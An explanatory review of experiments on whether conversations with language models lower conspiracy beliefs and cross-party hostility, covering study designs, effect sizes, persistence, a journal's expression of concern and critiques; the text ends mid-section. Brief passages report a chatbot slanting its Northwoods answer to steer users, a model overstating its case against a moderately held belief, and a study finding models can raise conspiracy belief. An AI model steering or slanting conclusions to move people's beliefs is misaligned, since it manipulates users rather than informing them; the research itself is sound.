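# Can conversations with AI shift entrenched beliefs and hostility toward people?

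## What the experiments measure, and what was believed before them

Since 2024, psychologists and political scientists have run experiments in which people talk with a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, about something they believe or a group they dislike. In some experiments the model argues against a conspiracy theory the person holds. In others it speaks as a typical supporter of the opposing party, or drafts statements that people on different sides of a dispute might all accept. The best-known result comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), which found that a short exchange with a chatbot lowered people's confidence in a conspiracy theory of their own choosing by about 20%.

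Changing someone's beliefs about a group may not change their feelings toward its members. For example, someone may believe that a secretive Jewish group controls the world's governments, and also dislike Jews. If the theory caused the dislike, giving it up after a conversation might end the dislike too. But the dislike may have come first and made the theory attractive.

Philosophers use the term idealized preferences for what a person would want after correcting false beliefs, learning the relevant facts and reflecting well. If hostility rests mostly on error, people's idealized preferences should be much less hostile than their present ones. Experiments that correct errors provide limited evidence on whether this is true.

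### The common design

Most of these experiments follow the same steps. Participants first give baseline ratings. Some experiments test debunking dialogues, in which a language model answers a person's stated reasons for a false belief with counter-evidence. In these, participants also write out the belief and the evidence they see for it, a model condenses this into one statement, and they rate how likely the statement is to be true. The researchers then randomly assign participants to discuss the belief with the model or to have a control conversation, a chat of the same form on an unrelated topic such as whether cats or dogs are better. Everyone repeats the ratings afterwards, and the researchers invite people back days, weeks or months later to rate once more.

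The control conversation matters because ratings can change even when the AI hasn't persuaded anyone. Researchers usually admit only people who rate the false belief above the midpoint of the scale. Some of those high scores are flukes, so the group tends to score lower the next time, an effect called regression to the mean. Ten minutes with a polite chatbot might also put people in a better mood. Both effects occur in the control group too, so comparing the groups cancels them out.

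This comparison can't rule out that participants changed their answers to please the researchers. People who have just read an AI's case against their belief can guess what the researchers hope to see, but people who chatted about pets get no such hint. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues therefore added another group, whose members had an unrelated chat and then read a message saying that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that such theories are dangerous. The message contained no counter-evidence. If participants were only trying to please the researchers, reported belief should have fallen about as much in this group as among the people who got the arguments, but it fell much less.

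In a more recent experiment on conspiracy theories about two shootings, which New Atlas described in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, some participants got a fact sheet with 15 pieces of information instead of a dialogue. Comparing the two tests whether conversation adds anything to reading, which a control chat about pets cannot test.

### Belief ratings, warmth and effect size

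Most of the results are reported on two scales, both from 0 to 100. A belief rating is a participant's confidence that a claim is true, where 0 is definitely false, 50 is uncertain and 100 is definitely true. Warmth is how favourably a participant rates a group on a "feeling thermometer". The group is often an outgroup, one the participant does not belong to, such as the opposing party. Political scientists use the same thermometer to measure affective polarization, the gap between warmth toward one's own party and warmth toward the other.

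Warmth is a narrow measure of hostility, since a person could rate Republicans ten degrees warmer and still not want one in the family. Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) note in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* that their feeling-thermometer results don't cover social distance, the traits people attribute to the other side, or support for anti-democratic action.

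Ten points of belief and ten degrees of warmth are also different things, so researchers convert both to an effect size, written *d*: the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings spread. Lira Luttges and colleagues had some Democrats talk for ten minutes with a chatbot that spoke as a typical Republican, while others chatted about cats and dogs. Average warmth toward Republicans afterwards was 29.2 in the group with the Republican chatbot and 17.0 in the pet group. The standard deviations were 22.3 and 19.8, or about 21 when pooled. So:

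*d* = (29.2 − 17.0) / 21 ≈ 0.58

If ratings followed a bell curve, a *d* of 0.58 would put about 72% of the people who talked with the Republican chatbot above the pet group's average. This figure is only a rough guide, because many Democrats rate Republicans at or near zero. A rating of 29 degrees is also still on the cold side of the scale.

Comparing studies by *d* alone can mislead, because the divisor can differ. In another study by the same team, all 500 participants talked with a chatbot from the other side, and the researchers compared each person's warmth before and after. Warmth rose by 4.3 degrees, with a reported *d* of 0.37. That *d* is well over half of 0.58, but the effect in degrees is only about a third as large. Dividing 4.3 by 0.37 gives a divisor of about 12 instead of 21, presumably because the calculation used the spread of individual changes, which is narrower than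 the spread of ratings across people.

### Three ways to report persistence

Persistence is the share of an immediate effect that researchers can still detect in a later survey. They can calculate it in more than one way, and the results can differ a lot on the same data. Rabb and colleagues recontacted their participants after about five weeks and published enough information to compare three of these methods.

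The most direct way to test whether an effect lasts is to compare the randomized groups again at follow-up. Because chance decided who had which conversation, any remaining difference should come from the conversation, unless people dropped out of the groups for different reasons. But the effect shrinks with time while the random variation in ratings does not, so a modest remaining effect can easily fail to reach statistical significance. A non-significant result therefore doesn't show that the effect is gone. The difference can also disappear because the control group changed its views. If the news in the meantime persuades everyone that a theory is false, the groups will look alike even though nobody in the treated group went back to believing it.

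Readers also make the opposite mistake when a surviving effect is statistically significant but small. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the AI's persuasive effect fell from 12.9 percentage points right after the conversation to 1.9 at recontact, which is still distinguishable from zero but only about a seventh of the original. There is also no agreed threshold for calling an effect lasting. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) described attitude changes as durable when 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month.

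Researchers can instead compare the treated group's average with its own starting point. In the debunking group of Rabb and colleagues, average belief was 82.3 before the conversation, 67.4 right after it and 70.3 at recontact. The drop was 14.9 points at first and 12.0 later, so 80% of it remained. This comparison ignores the control group and so loses every protection described above. Belief in the control group had also drifted down by recontact, which Rabb and colleagues attributed to regression to the mean, so some of the 12-point drop would probably have happened without any debunking. Similarly, even if treated participants' ratings stayed flat after the conversation, the effect shrank if control ratings fell over the same weeks.

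The remaining method works person by person. It takes each participant's change from the start to just after the conversation, and asks how well that predicts the change from the start to the follow-up:

later change = *a* + *b* × immediate change + *c* × starting rating

*b* is 1 if everyone keeps all of the change in their views and 0 if none of it lasts. Rabb and colleagues obtained 0.49 and reported that 49% of the original effect remained. They prefer this regression because it is more precise, as it accounts for the fact that people whose views did not change during the conversation have no effect to preserve.

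But nobody randomized how much each person changed. Someone who lowers a rating from 80 to 70 just by thinking it over may still be near 70 a month later, which would raise *b* above zero even without a chatbot. The coefficient measures how well individual changes last, whatever caused them. Among participants who began with an unfavourable view of Jews, the regression estimate was that 53% of the improvement remained, but the comparison of randomized groups at follow-up found no significant effect on those attitudes. Rabb and colleagues suggest that the subgroup was too small and the first effect too modest for the group comparison to detect. They may well be right, since the subgroup started with only 266 people. Still, only the group comparison could show that the conversation itself had a lasting effect on these feelings, so that effect has not been established.

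### Needs or evidence: the dispute before 2024

Before 2024, psychologists mostly explained conspiracy beliefs by what the beliefs do for the people who hold them. Costello and colleagues summarize this literature in order to challenge it. A conspiracy theory can make people feel in control, certain or unusual, and it can mark them as members of a group. People who get these benefits from a theory will selectively ignore evidence against it, which is a form of motivated reasoning. On this view, facts should be nearly useless for changing believers' minds, because believers at some level want to believe, and change would have to start with the underlying need or identity. There was also little evidence that any intervention worked on people who already believed.

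Costello and colleagues explained those failures differently. Committed believers often know a great deal about their theory, much of it wrong, and can out-argue a sceptic who has not studied it. Two people may also hold the same theory for unrelated reasons, and a standard rebuttal may answer neither. Rabb and colleagues later found similar variety in their own data. In their study, 112 participants discussed the "Great Replacement", a theory that Jews are deliberately engineering demographic change, and 60% of the claims offered in its support were each made by only one person.

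Both views predict that generic corrections will do badly, so a record of failed corrections could not decide between them. That record was also disputed. A 2023 meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracín, pooling 75 studies, put the average effect of correcting misinformation about science at *d* = 0.11, which was not distinguishable from zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, reject that null result. A test that could separate the two views would give a large number of believers evidence fitted to each person's own reasons, which language models made practical. If needs or identity hold the belief in place, even fitted evidence should fail, and fail worst with the people to whom the theory matters most.

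Research on fact-checks had meanwhile produced some discouraging evidence about feelings. During the 2020 US election, researchers ran eight experiments with a total of 17,629 participants. According to *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections*, which recalculates the published results, fact-checks shifted warmth toward the people and institutions in the disputed claims by 0.80 points. They shifted factual beliefs roughly thirteen times as much. About 49% of the effect on beliefs remained after one week, and after more than two weeks the researchers could no longer distinguish it from zero. These results are a limited guide to the effects of AI dialogues, because a fact-check typically corrects a single claim about a politician, and a voter who dislikes that politician usually has plenty of other reasons.

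### What conversations between people had achieved

Two earlier studies used human conversation partners and tried to change feelings directly, with little correction of facts. Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably reducing transphobia*, tested deep canvassing, a long, non-judgmental conversation in which people exchange personal stories to reduce prejudice. As Scientific American recounted in *How to Shift Anti-Transgender Attitudes*, the study that made the method famous rested largely on fabricated data, and Broockman and Kalla noticed the problems while preparing their own study.

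For the new study, 56 canvassers knocked on doors in the Miami area and spoke with 501 voters. They talked with some voters about recycling and with the others, for about ten minutes, about transgender people. In the conversations about transgender people, they asked voters to recall being judged for being different and then to connect that memory with what transgender people go through. Warmth toward transgender people was about 10 points higher in this group than in the recycling group, and the randomized groups still differed in their acceptance of transgender people three months later. At six weeks, the researchers showed participants a hostile political advertisement. Support for a law against discrimination fell in both groups and then recovered, and the gap between the groups remained. The study could not establish which part of the conversation caused the change.

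Santoro and Broockman (2022), in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, paired Democrats with Republicans for video calls of about twelve minutes. In their first experiment, all the pairs talked about their idea of a perfect day, but only the treated pairs knew that they supported opposing parties. Knowing this raised warmth toward the other party's voters by 9 degrees (*d* = 0.34). Three months later the difference had disappeared (*d* = −0.02). Even when the increase in warmth was largest, it brought no reliable change in political attitudes such as willingness to vote against one's own party's candidates when they violate democratic norms.

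A second experiment, with 338 people, added pairs who discussed what they liked about their own party and pairs who discussed what they disliked about the other one. The perfect-day conversation raised warmth again (*d* = 0.41). Neither political topic raised it significantly, and people who explained the merits of their own party felt less listened to. The groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit from the political conversations, but warmth was clearly lower after them than after the perfect-day ones.

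The doorstep effect may have lasted when this one faded because of the canvassers' script. Santoro and Broockman point out that it includes steps meant to make people think hard about the subject, which should help a change to stick. Two strangers chatting about a perfect day are unlikely to give each other much new information to think through, and afterwards both return to the social surroundings that polarized them. However, CIVICA's *Bridging the divide* describes another experiment with cross-party conversations in which the drop in affective polarization was still there after three months.

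## The 2024 experiment on conspiracy beliefs

Costello and colleagues tested whether evidence tailored to each believer's own reasons would work where generic corrections had failed. They ran one study in January 2024 and a second in February and March, both with American adults from a paid survey panel. Participants chose the theories themselves, each naming one they found credible, so the model had to respond to theories ranging from the Kennedy assassination to hidden aliens.

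### How the conversations worked

The experiment followed the usual steps of a debunking dialogue. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, summarized each participant's description of the theory in one sentence, which the participant then rated. The researchers instructed the model to phrase the belief as a plain assertion that the participant would agree with, without calling it a conspiracy theory or judging it. They excluded people who hadn't described a conspiracy theory, people who rated theirs below 50, and people who found the summary inaccurate.

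The researchers told all participants that they were about to talk with an AI, and randomly assigned 60% to discuss their theory and 40% to a control conversation. In the debunking dialogues, the model received the summary and the participant's rating, and the participant's own account of the evidence opened the conversation. The researchers instructed the model to "very effectively persuade" the person to stop believing the theory, to build on the person's own reasoning, and to use simple language. The model had no internet access.

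Each conversation had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average. The model's replies were often hundreds of words long, with lists and section headings, so taking part was more like reading a short article written for the participant than chatting.

People in the control group talked with the same model about the American medical system, their experiences with firefighters, or whether cats or dogs are better. In the pet conversation the model was supposed to disagree with the participant. Results didn't differ significantly between the three topics, which suggests that merely having an AI argue with you doesn't lower your belief in a conspiracy theory.

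The model could respond to a believer's specific evidence, such as the common argument that the hijacked planes couldn't have brought down the World Trade Center because jet fuel doesn't burn hot enough to melt steel. *Kako razbiti teorije zarote*, the Slovenian version of an essay Costello, Pennycook and Rand wrote for MIT Technology Review, describes the chatbot's answer. The chatbot agrees that jet fuel can't melt steel, but cites the American Institute of Steel Construction as saying that burning jet fuel gets hot enough to cut steel's strength by more than half, which is enough to make such a tower collapse. In an interview carried by To Vima, Rand said that steel has lost about half its strength at 1,100 degrees Fahrenheit.

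In this case the believer's fact is true, but the believer also wrongly assumes, usually without saying so, that a steel frame has to melt before it fails. A general defence of the official account could easily fail to address this assumption. Explaining how steel fails would be useless against a participant in the study who thought 9/11 was an inside job because too many Americans had profited from it.

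Other exchanges go less smoothly. In *Debunkbot Analysis* (2025), Dollman describes using debunkbot.com, the public version of the chatbot, to discuss the theory that Covid-19 came from a laboratory in Wuhan. He found the replies friendly but long, general and somewhat evasive when he pressed for particulars. Late in the conversation, he asked for the single most damaging piece of evidence against the theory and got the most convincing answer so far. He suspected that the model was too reactive and debated too much on the believer's terms.

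### How far belief fell

The detailed results come from the 2024 version of the paper. The researchers have since corrected their data, but the main finding is still that belief in the conspiracy theories fell by about 20%.

In Study 1, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the debunking group than in the control group. Belief dropped 21.4% from its starting level in the debunking group and 1.0% in the control group. Study 1 began with a questionnaire about 15 popular conspiracy theories, and the researchers worried that it had suggested theories to participants. They removed it in Study 2, where belief fell by 12.3 points more in the debunking group than in the control group. The drops from starting levels were 19.4% and 2.9%.

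The 20% reduction is relative to the starting rating, and most people still believed their theory afterwards. The debunking group in Study 1 started at an average of 83.6, and a 21.4% reduction leaves about 66. The survey labelled 75 as "probably true", so the average rating ended up between that and uncertain. After the conversation, 27.4% of the debunking group rated their theory below the midpoint, compared with 2.4% of the control group.

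The effect sizes, *d* = 1.15 in Study 1 and 0.79 in Study 2, look very large for an eight-minute conversation, partly because of how the researchers selected participants. They admitted only people with starting ratings of 50 or above, so the ratings covered only half of the scale, and they then divided the change by the standard deviation of those ratings. In Study 1, a change of 16.8 points and a *d* of 1.15 imply a standard deviation of about 15. With the standard deviation of about 21 that Lira Luttges and colleagues found in their warmth ratings, the same change would give a *d* of 0.8. The change in points is therefore easier to interpret than *d*.

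Asking people to write out their reasons might also have inflated the first rating, leaving more room for it to fall. The researchers could check this for 303 people whose theory matched an item they had rated on the opening questionnaire, before writing anything. Their belief in that item fell 12.0 points more in the debunking group than in the control group, so the writing task doesn't explain most of the effect.

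Belief fell by a statistically significant amount for 11 of the study's 12 categories of conspiracy theory. It fell by 10.6 points for theories about fraud in the 2020 US election and 11.8 points for those about Covid-19, two subjects on which one might expect party loyalty to make people harder to persuade.

### Ten days and two months later

The researchers invited the participants of Study 1 back after ten days and again after two months. Their main test compared the debunking group's later belief ratings with its ratings right after the conversation. At two months the difference was 0.03 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.24 to 2.31, which is narrow enough to rule out much of a rebound on average.

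Dropouts could distort this result, for instance if people who went back to their theory avoided the follow-up. About 32% of the debunking group and 31% of the control group were missing at two months. In the debunking group, those who left had started with about the same level of belief as those who stayed. The researchers also ran a check that assumed everyone missing had returned to their original belief, and still found an effect of 12.7 points. However, they put the missing share in this check at 14%, which is far too low for the two-month survey.

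The effect persisted much better than those of earlier fact-checks and cross-party conversations. Costello and colleagues attribute this to people having thought seriously about the arguments, since psychologists have found that attitudes changed this way tend to last. The experiment didn't test that explanation directly.

### The most committed believers

On the needs-based view, the effect should be weakest among the people to whom the theory matters most. Participants in Study 2 rated how important the theory was to their beliefs or their understanding of the world, from 0 to 8. Among those who chose 8, belief fell by 5.8 points more than in the control group, less than half the study's average effect. The confidence interval, from 0.3 to 11.4, only just excluded zero.

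General conspiracy thinking made less difference. Among the tenth of participants who scored highest on the questionnaire about 15 theories, and who endorsed nearly all of them, belief fell by 9.1 points. Participants who distrusted AI or public institutions also changed less than others. A separate analysis used machine learning to estimate the effect for many participant profiles, and belief fell in every one, by between 6.6 and 20.5 points.

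The participants were committed believers by the standards of an online survey. The researchers note that people who are active in conspiracy groups or attend their events might respond differently. Such people might also refuse to have the conversation at all.

### Other theories and intended behaviour

The model discussed only one theory with each person, but Study 1 measured belief in the 15 popular theories before and after the conversation. Average belief in those that didn't match the theory under discussion fell by 3.1 points in the debunking group and rose by 1.6 in the control group. The control group's rise, which has no obvious explanation, accounts for about a third of the gap.

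Many participants hadn't believed most of these theories, so their ratings had little room to fall. Among the theories that people did believe, ratings fell by 9.4 points in the debunking group and 3.3 in the control group. The difference between the groups was 6.1 points at first and 5.3 points two months later. Because both differences are between randomized groups, they are good evidence that the debunking conversation had a lasting effect on beliefs it didn't address.

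Study 2 included questions about behaviour. People in the debunking group became more willing to ignore or unfollow social media accounts that promote the theory, and to ignore or argue with people who believe it. Both shifts were about 0.4 standard deviations. Intentions to join a protest in support of the theory were low from the start and fell slightly, but not significantly.

The researchers also tried to measure something closer to actual behaviour. They had GPT-4 Turbo write a petition against each participant's theory and asked the participant to sign it. Other people rated 404 of the petitions, and only about half were judged by a majority of raters to oppose the theory, so the researchers discarded the results. For someone who thought the government was hiding aliens, for example, the model wrote a petition for more government transparency about aliens.

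None of these outcomes measures feelings toward the people a theory accuses. The most common themes in both studies were the Kennedy assassination and aliens, where the supposed villains are mostly government agencies. Greater willingness to ignore or argue with believers isn't a reduction in hostility either. Someone who has just given up a theory may have less patience for those who still hold it.

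### True conspiracies and false claims

A model instructed to talk people out of conspiracy theories might also talk them out of true ones. In Study 2, 1.2% of participants named a conspiracy that had really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's programme of mind-control experiments. Their belief rose by 6.5 points relative to the control group, but with so few people, the confidence interval ran from −39 to 52, so the estimate alone is nearly useless. It is somewhat more informative that this effect differed statistically significantly from the effect on the other theories. Belief fell most, by 16.3 points, for the theories the model rated least plausible.

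The model can still slant its account of a true conspiracy. For Semafor's *Conversations with AI chatbot significantly reduced conspiracy beliefs* (2024), a reporter gave the chatbot text about Operation Northwoods, a Cold War proposal to stage terrorist acts against Americans to win support for a war on Cuba. The chatbot agreed that the plan had existed, but presented the fact that it was never carried out as a sign that democratic oversight worked. Costello told the reporter that this wasn't ideal. He thought that because the model couldn't deny the facts, it might have been trying to do its job by steering the user away from conspiratorial thinking about government in general.

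Dollman had a similar experience when he told the public chatbot that ketogenic diets might have health benefits beyond cutting calories, an idea he had given a 55% chance of being true. The model argued as if he had been certain of something absurd. It had instructions to lower belief, but none to stop at a reasonable level of confidence. Dollman suggests a chatbot that would instead aim for the probability the evidence supports.

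The researchers hired a professional fact-checker to examine 128 of the model's claims, taken from example conversations about 11 kinds of conspiracy theory. The fact-checker rated 127 as true and one as misleading, and found no political bias. This suggests that the model rarely fabricated claims, but the sample came from a handful of the roughly 1,300 debunking dialogues. Checking claims one by one would also probably miss the slant in the Northwoods answer, where the facts were right but the conclusion was doubtful.

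### The expression of concern and the correction

In February 2026 the paper won the Newcomb Cleveland Prize, which the American Association for the Advancement of Science gives for an outstanding paper in its journal Science. In *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*, Bittel reported Costello's recollection that the team re-checked all the data because the effect was four to five times larger than they had expected.

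In June 2026 Science attached an expression of concern to the 2024 paper, a notice that warns readers about possible problems while the journal looks into them. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the analysis hadn't applied the rules for excluding participants as the paper described, and a mistake in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset. These errors made it hard for outsiders to reproduce some of the published values. The researchers gave Science the raw data and a corrected analysis, and reported that the new results matched the old ones in direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

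The 2024 paper gives slightly inconsistent numbers for Study 1. It reports that 72.2% of 1,055 people qualified, which is about 762, but its description of the methods lists 774 people in the analysis.

On 29 September 2026 the researchers published corrected data, with a revised abstract, as *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The main changes are in the number of participants:

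| | 2024 version | Corrected data, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Screened participants, Study 1 | 774 | 748 |
| Screened participants, Study 2 | 1,553 | 1,346 |
| Participants given in the abstract | 2,190 | 2,044 |
| Average fall in belief | about 20% | about 20% |
| Effect still present after | 2 months | 2 months |

The two corrected samples total 2,094 people, of whom 2,044 rated their beliefs both before and after the conversation. Study 2's sample shrank by about 13%, but the main result held.

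The revised abstract also keeps the findings on deeply entrenched beliefs, other conspiracy theories and behavioural intentions. It doesn't repeat the more precise numbers, such as the 16.8 and 12.3 points or the 27.4% who fell below the midpoint, so these are best read as approximate. The estimates for small subgroups are the most likely to have changed. The lower bound for the most committed believers was only 0.3 points, so a small change could make that effect statistically non-significant.

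The correction also resolves a mismatch between the paper and its code. According to the paper, the main estimates used robust standard errors, which allow for ratings being more scattered in some groups than in others. The original code used ordinary standard errors, and the corrected analysis keeps them. The choice affects the margins of error more than the size of the effect.

It is unclear whether Science has formally published the correction. The researchers have prepared replacement supplementary materials and corrected figures, as they would for a formal notice, but the assurance that the conclusions hold still comes from them, not the journal.

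### Reproductions and follow-ups

New data from other researchers are better evidence than a re-analysis by the original team. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College who wasn't involved in the paper, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced its results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). He gave no effect sizes there, so his account is better evidence that the effect exists than of exactly how large it is. Nyhan also argued that journals should rerun an article's analysis from the authors' data and code before accepting it, which might have caught these errors in 2024.

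Dollman examined what happened when ordinary visitors tried debunkbot.com. He calls his analysis a replication too, but it wasn't a randomized experiment and didn't use the data from Science. The site had drawn more than 30,000 people by January 2025, most of whom left before finishing. Of those who finished and let researchers use their data, 61% became less certain of the theory they had entered, 23% didn't change and 17% became more certain. The most common pair of ratings, at 9%, was 100 both before and after.

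There was no control group, and the visitors were unusual. They were highly educated, 68% leaned Democratic, and some were probably there to tease the chatbot, such as those who professed to believe that birds aren't real. Most people moved toward doubt, as in the experiment, but the result can't show how much of that change the arguments caused. A sizeable minority moved the other way, which an average fall of 20% would not reveal.

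The original team has also tried the method on theories too new to have many rebuttals. According to New Atlas, they recruited 1,514 American adults with conspiratorial beliefs about either the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 or the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, shortly after each event. The chatbot, now running on Google's Gemini models, had to say when too little was known to draw a conclusion. It could still counter the theories, and there were signs that one conversation made people less susceptible to theories about later events. Other follow-ups have tested why the dialogues work and whether they can reduce belief in antisemitic theories.

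### Do psychological needs still matter?

Costello and colleagues concluded that their findings call into question theories that treat psychological needs as the main driver of conspiracy belief. Robbie Sutton, a social psychologist at the University of Kent who studies such beliefs, disagreed. He told Semafor that the researchers had misrepresented the existing theories and confused what reduces conspiracy belief with what causes it. Euronews (2024) reported that he called the reduction in belief significant but had a reservation about its strength.

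Someone might take up a conspiracy theory because it restores a feeling of control, and later doubt it because the evidence turns out to be bad. Changing a belief with evidence therefore doesn't show that psychological needs had nothing to do with its adoption, just as stopping a headache with a painkiller doesn't show that dehydration had nothing to do with the headache. The experiment began with people who already believed, so it provides little evidence about how they came to believe. It also didn't measure whether anyone felt more secure or more in control afterwards, so whatever needs the participants had may well have remained.

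Other critics focused on how much belief remained. The sociologist Jaron Harambam told Semafor that the reduction was relatively small, which to him showed that social and political factors influence people more than facts do. Daniel Toribio-Flórez, a psychologist also at Kent, noted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversing with a chatbot helps to reduce beliefs in conspiracy theories* (2024) that a person whose confidence falls from 95% to 85% still believes the theory. He thought it was too early to give up on interventions that address needs, and expected the method to work less well on radicalised groups.

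The researchers respond that the model changed minds without attending to needs. They had GPT-4 Turbo classify the conversations, and it found extensive use of evidence-based alternative explanations in 83% of them and little that addressed emotions or needs. Nobody systematically checked these classifications by hand. In a later experiment that MIT Sloan described, a model instructed to persuade without facts had no success. The researchers grant that needs may play some part in forming and maintaining conspiracy beliefs, but they claim that evidence can change such beliefs anyway.

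That narrower claim is well supported, and it contradicts the strong version of the needs theory, under which facts should be nearly useless. Sutton is right that it doesn't refute the weaker versions. The results even give them some support, because the effect was less than half as large among the people to whom their conspiracy theory mattered most. Kerem Oktar, a cognitive scientist at Princeton, gave a reason to expect this in Nautilus' *Conspiracy Theorists Can Be Deprogrammed* (2025). People have a lot to lose by giving up a belief that ties them to a family, religion or political group, and information doesn't reduce that loss.

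But the belief that remained after the conversations is weaker evidence of unmet needs than Harambam suggests. Someone who has collected arguments for a theory over many years might reasonably keep some confidence in it after eight minutes of rebuttal, even with no emotional stake in it. And if people had switched to other conspiracy theories to meet the same need, belief in those theories should have risen after the conversations. Instead, it fell and was still lower two months later.

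## Later tests of why debunking dialogues work

The 2024 experiment showed that a debunking dialogue lowers belief, but not which part of it is responsible. Participants read counter-evidence tailored to their own reasons. They also got eight minutes of polite attention, long and fluent replies, and a chance to rethink their belief, all from a machine they may have considered neutral. Later experiments varied these features separately.

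### Taking the dialogue apart

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2025), in *Just the facts*, ran an experiment with 1,297 people in eight groups, whose conversations with GPT-4 differed in how the researchers framed them or in how the model argued. The changes included these:

| What changed | Explanation this tests | Did belief still fall? |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers told people that the AI aimed to change their minds | The AI catches people off guard | Yes |
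| The researchers asked people to debate the AI | People give in because the chat feels cooperative | Yes |
| The AI offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade | Skilful rhetoric does the work | Yes |
| The AI kept its replies concise | Long replies overwhelm people | Yes |
| The AI tried to persuade without any counter-evidence | Attention, rapport and rhetoric are enough | No |

Only removing counter-evidence from the dialogues undermined their effect. If the eight groups were equal in size, each had about 160 people, too few to rule out a small effect of persuasion without facts. But groups of that size were large enough to detect the effect of the other dialogues, so attention and rhetoric can't explain most of that effect.

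The researchers also examined which tactics were associated with belief change. They scored the model's arguments on 18 scales and grouped these into six strategies, such as building rapport, asking questions and reasoning from evidence. Reasoning was the only strategy that statistically accounted for part of the fall in belief. This analysis is weaker evidence than the comparison of groups, because the model adapted its tactics to each person. Someone who offered detailed arguments may have prompted the model to use more reasoning and also have been more willing to change their mind.

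Participants who felt persuaded overwhelmingly credited the AI's rational, evidence-focused approach. But people may like to think that reasons persuaded them, so their accounts are weak evidence of what changed their minds. The dialogues also had a larger effect on people who scored high on actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to consider evidence against one's own views.

People respond to what looks to them like evidence, so dialogues can persuade them even when the evidence is poor. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that models can also raise belief in conspiracy theories.

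### Does the messenger matter?

People might accept a correction from a machine that they would reject from a person, perhaps because they think a machine takes no side, or because conceding a point to it is less embarrassing. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested whether debunking dialogues work for this reason. Each of their 955 participants described a conspiracy belief or another poorly supported belief, then talked with an AI that used facts to argue against it. The researchers told some participants that they were talking with an AI tool and others that they were talking with a human expert. They also varied whether the AI wrote in a human-like, conversational tone.

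Confidence fell for both kinds of belief, and Boissin and colleagues found no significant differences between the versions. The same arguments apparently work under either label. But the experiment didn't involve any actual experts, and a human debunker would have to come up with arguments against whatever theory the person held while the person waited.

Some evidence suggests that labeling a chatbot as AI makes it slightly less persuasive. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that chatbots lower such beliefs despite being perceived as AI. In the interview carried by To Vima, Rand described unpublished experiments with affirming, neutral and condescending chatbots. The affirming one did no better than the neutral one. The condescending one did somewhat worse, but only when people knew it was an AI. When the researchers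 presented it as an expert, its condescension made no difference.

A reputation for bias reduces persuasion more than the "AI" label does. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which people led to see a chatbot as politically biased were less likely to call it persuasive (*d* = −0.31 for the stronger of two versions). The lack of a difference between the "AI" and "human expert" labels may therefore mean that both seemed credible enough for participants to consider the arguments, not that people ignore the source.

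### Questions instead of counter-evidence

Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024), in *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks*, tested a chatbot that offered no facts. Street epistemology means discussing with people how they came to believe something and how reliable their method was, without arguing against the belief. The chatbot first asked people for their reasons for believing a conspiracy theory and then for their doubts.

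The researchers surveyed 2,036 American adults in April 2024. Most rated seven conspiracy theories from 0 to 10. For each of these people, the researchers picked a theory the person agreed with, preferably one rated close to 8, so that the person probably had some doubts about it. They then randomly assigned people to talk with the chatbot, write down their reservations about the theory, or write down their reasons for believing it. Another group wrote down reservations about an ordinary food claim, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism.

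Average belief fell significantly in all four groups, and no group differed significantly from any other. The chatbot therefore showed no advantage over an empty text box. Belief fell even among people who had listed only reasons in favour of their theory. Meyer and colleagues point to research on the "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people who try to explain something discover they understand it less well than they thought.

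Regression to the mean could produce the same pattern. Every group did some kind of reflection task, so there was no control conversation to show how far ratings would have fallen anyway. In the 2024 experiment, the control groups' ratings barely fell, which suggests regression to the mean may be small. But those participants came from a different panel and used a different scale, so they can't replace the missing control group.

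This also makes it hard to say whether the street epistemologist result conflicts with *Just the facts*, where persuasion without counter-evidence had no effect. Gentle questions may work better than that kind of persuasion, or neither may do much and only *Just the facts* had the comparison needed to show it.

None of the tasks had a significant effect on belief in the third of participants most inclined to see events as the product of conspiracies, and some of the estimates for this group pointed toward stronger belief. Belief also didn't change significantly among people who said it was "extremely important" to them that their view was accurate. Meyer and colleagues suspect that these people were really reporting how sure they were of being right.

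Counter-evidence seems to work on a wider range of people. In the 2024 experiment, belief fell even among the most conspiracy-minded tenth of participants. But the two studies measured conspiracy thinking differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Reflection also weakened confidence in the food claims about as much as in the conspiracy theories. If the effect is real, just asking people to reflect might weaken true beliefs as easily as false ones. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge this risk but see an advantage in a chatbot that introduces no facts, because it can't mislead people with invented ones and leaves them to judge for themselves.

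### Theories only a few days old

If debunking dialogues work by presenting counter-evidence, they should be less effective when hardly any exists. According to The Star's *Why AI is better than humans* (2024), the psychologists Bence Bago and Jean-François Bonnefon raised this concern in an essay accompanying the 2024 paper. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), Costello, Rabb and colleagues tested it after the July 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life and the September 2025 killing of Charlie Kirk.

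In both experiments, the researchers assigned half the participants to a debunking dialogue of at least five rounds, a quarter to a fact sheet, and a quarter to a control conversation. The fact sheet cited mainstream news organizations, including both Fox News and CNN in the Trump experiment.

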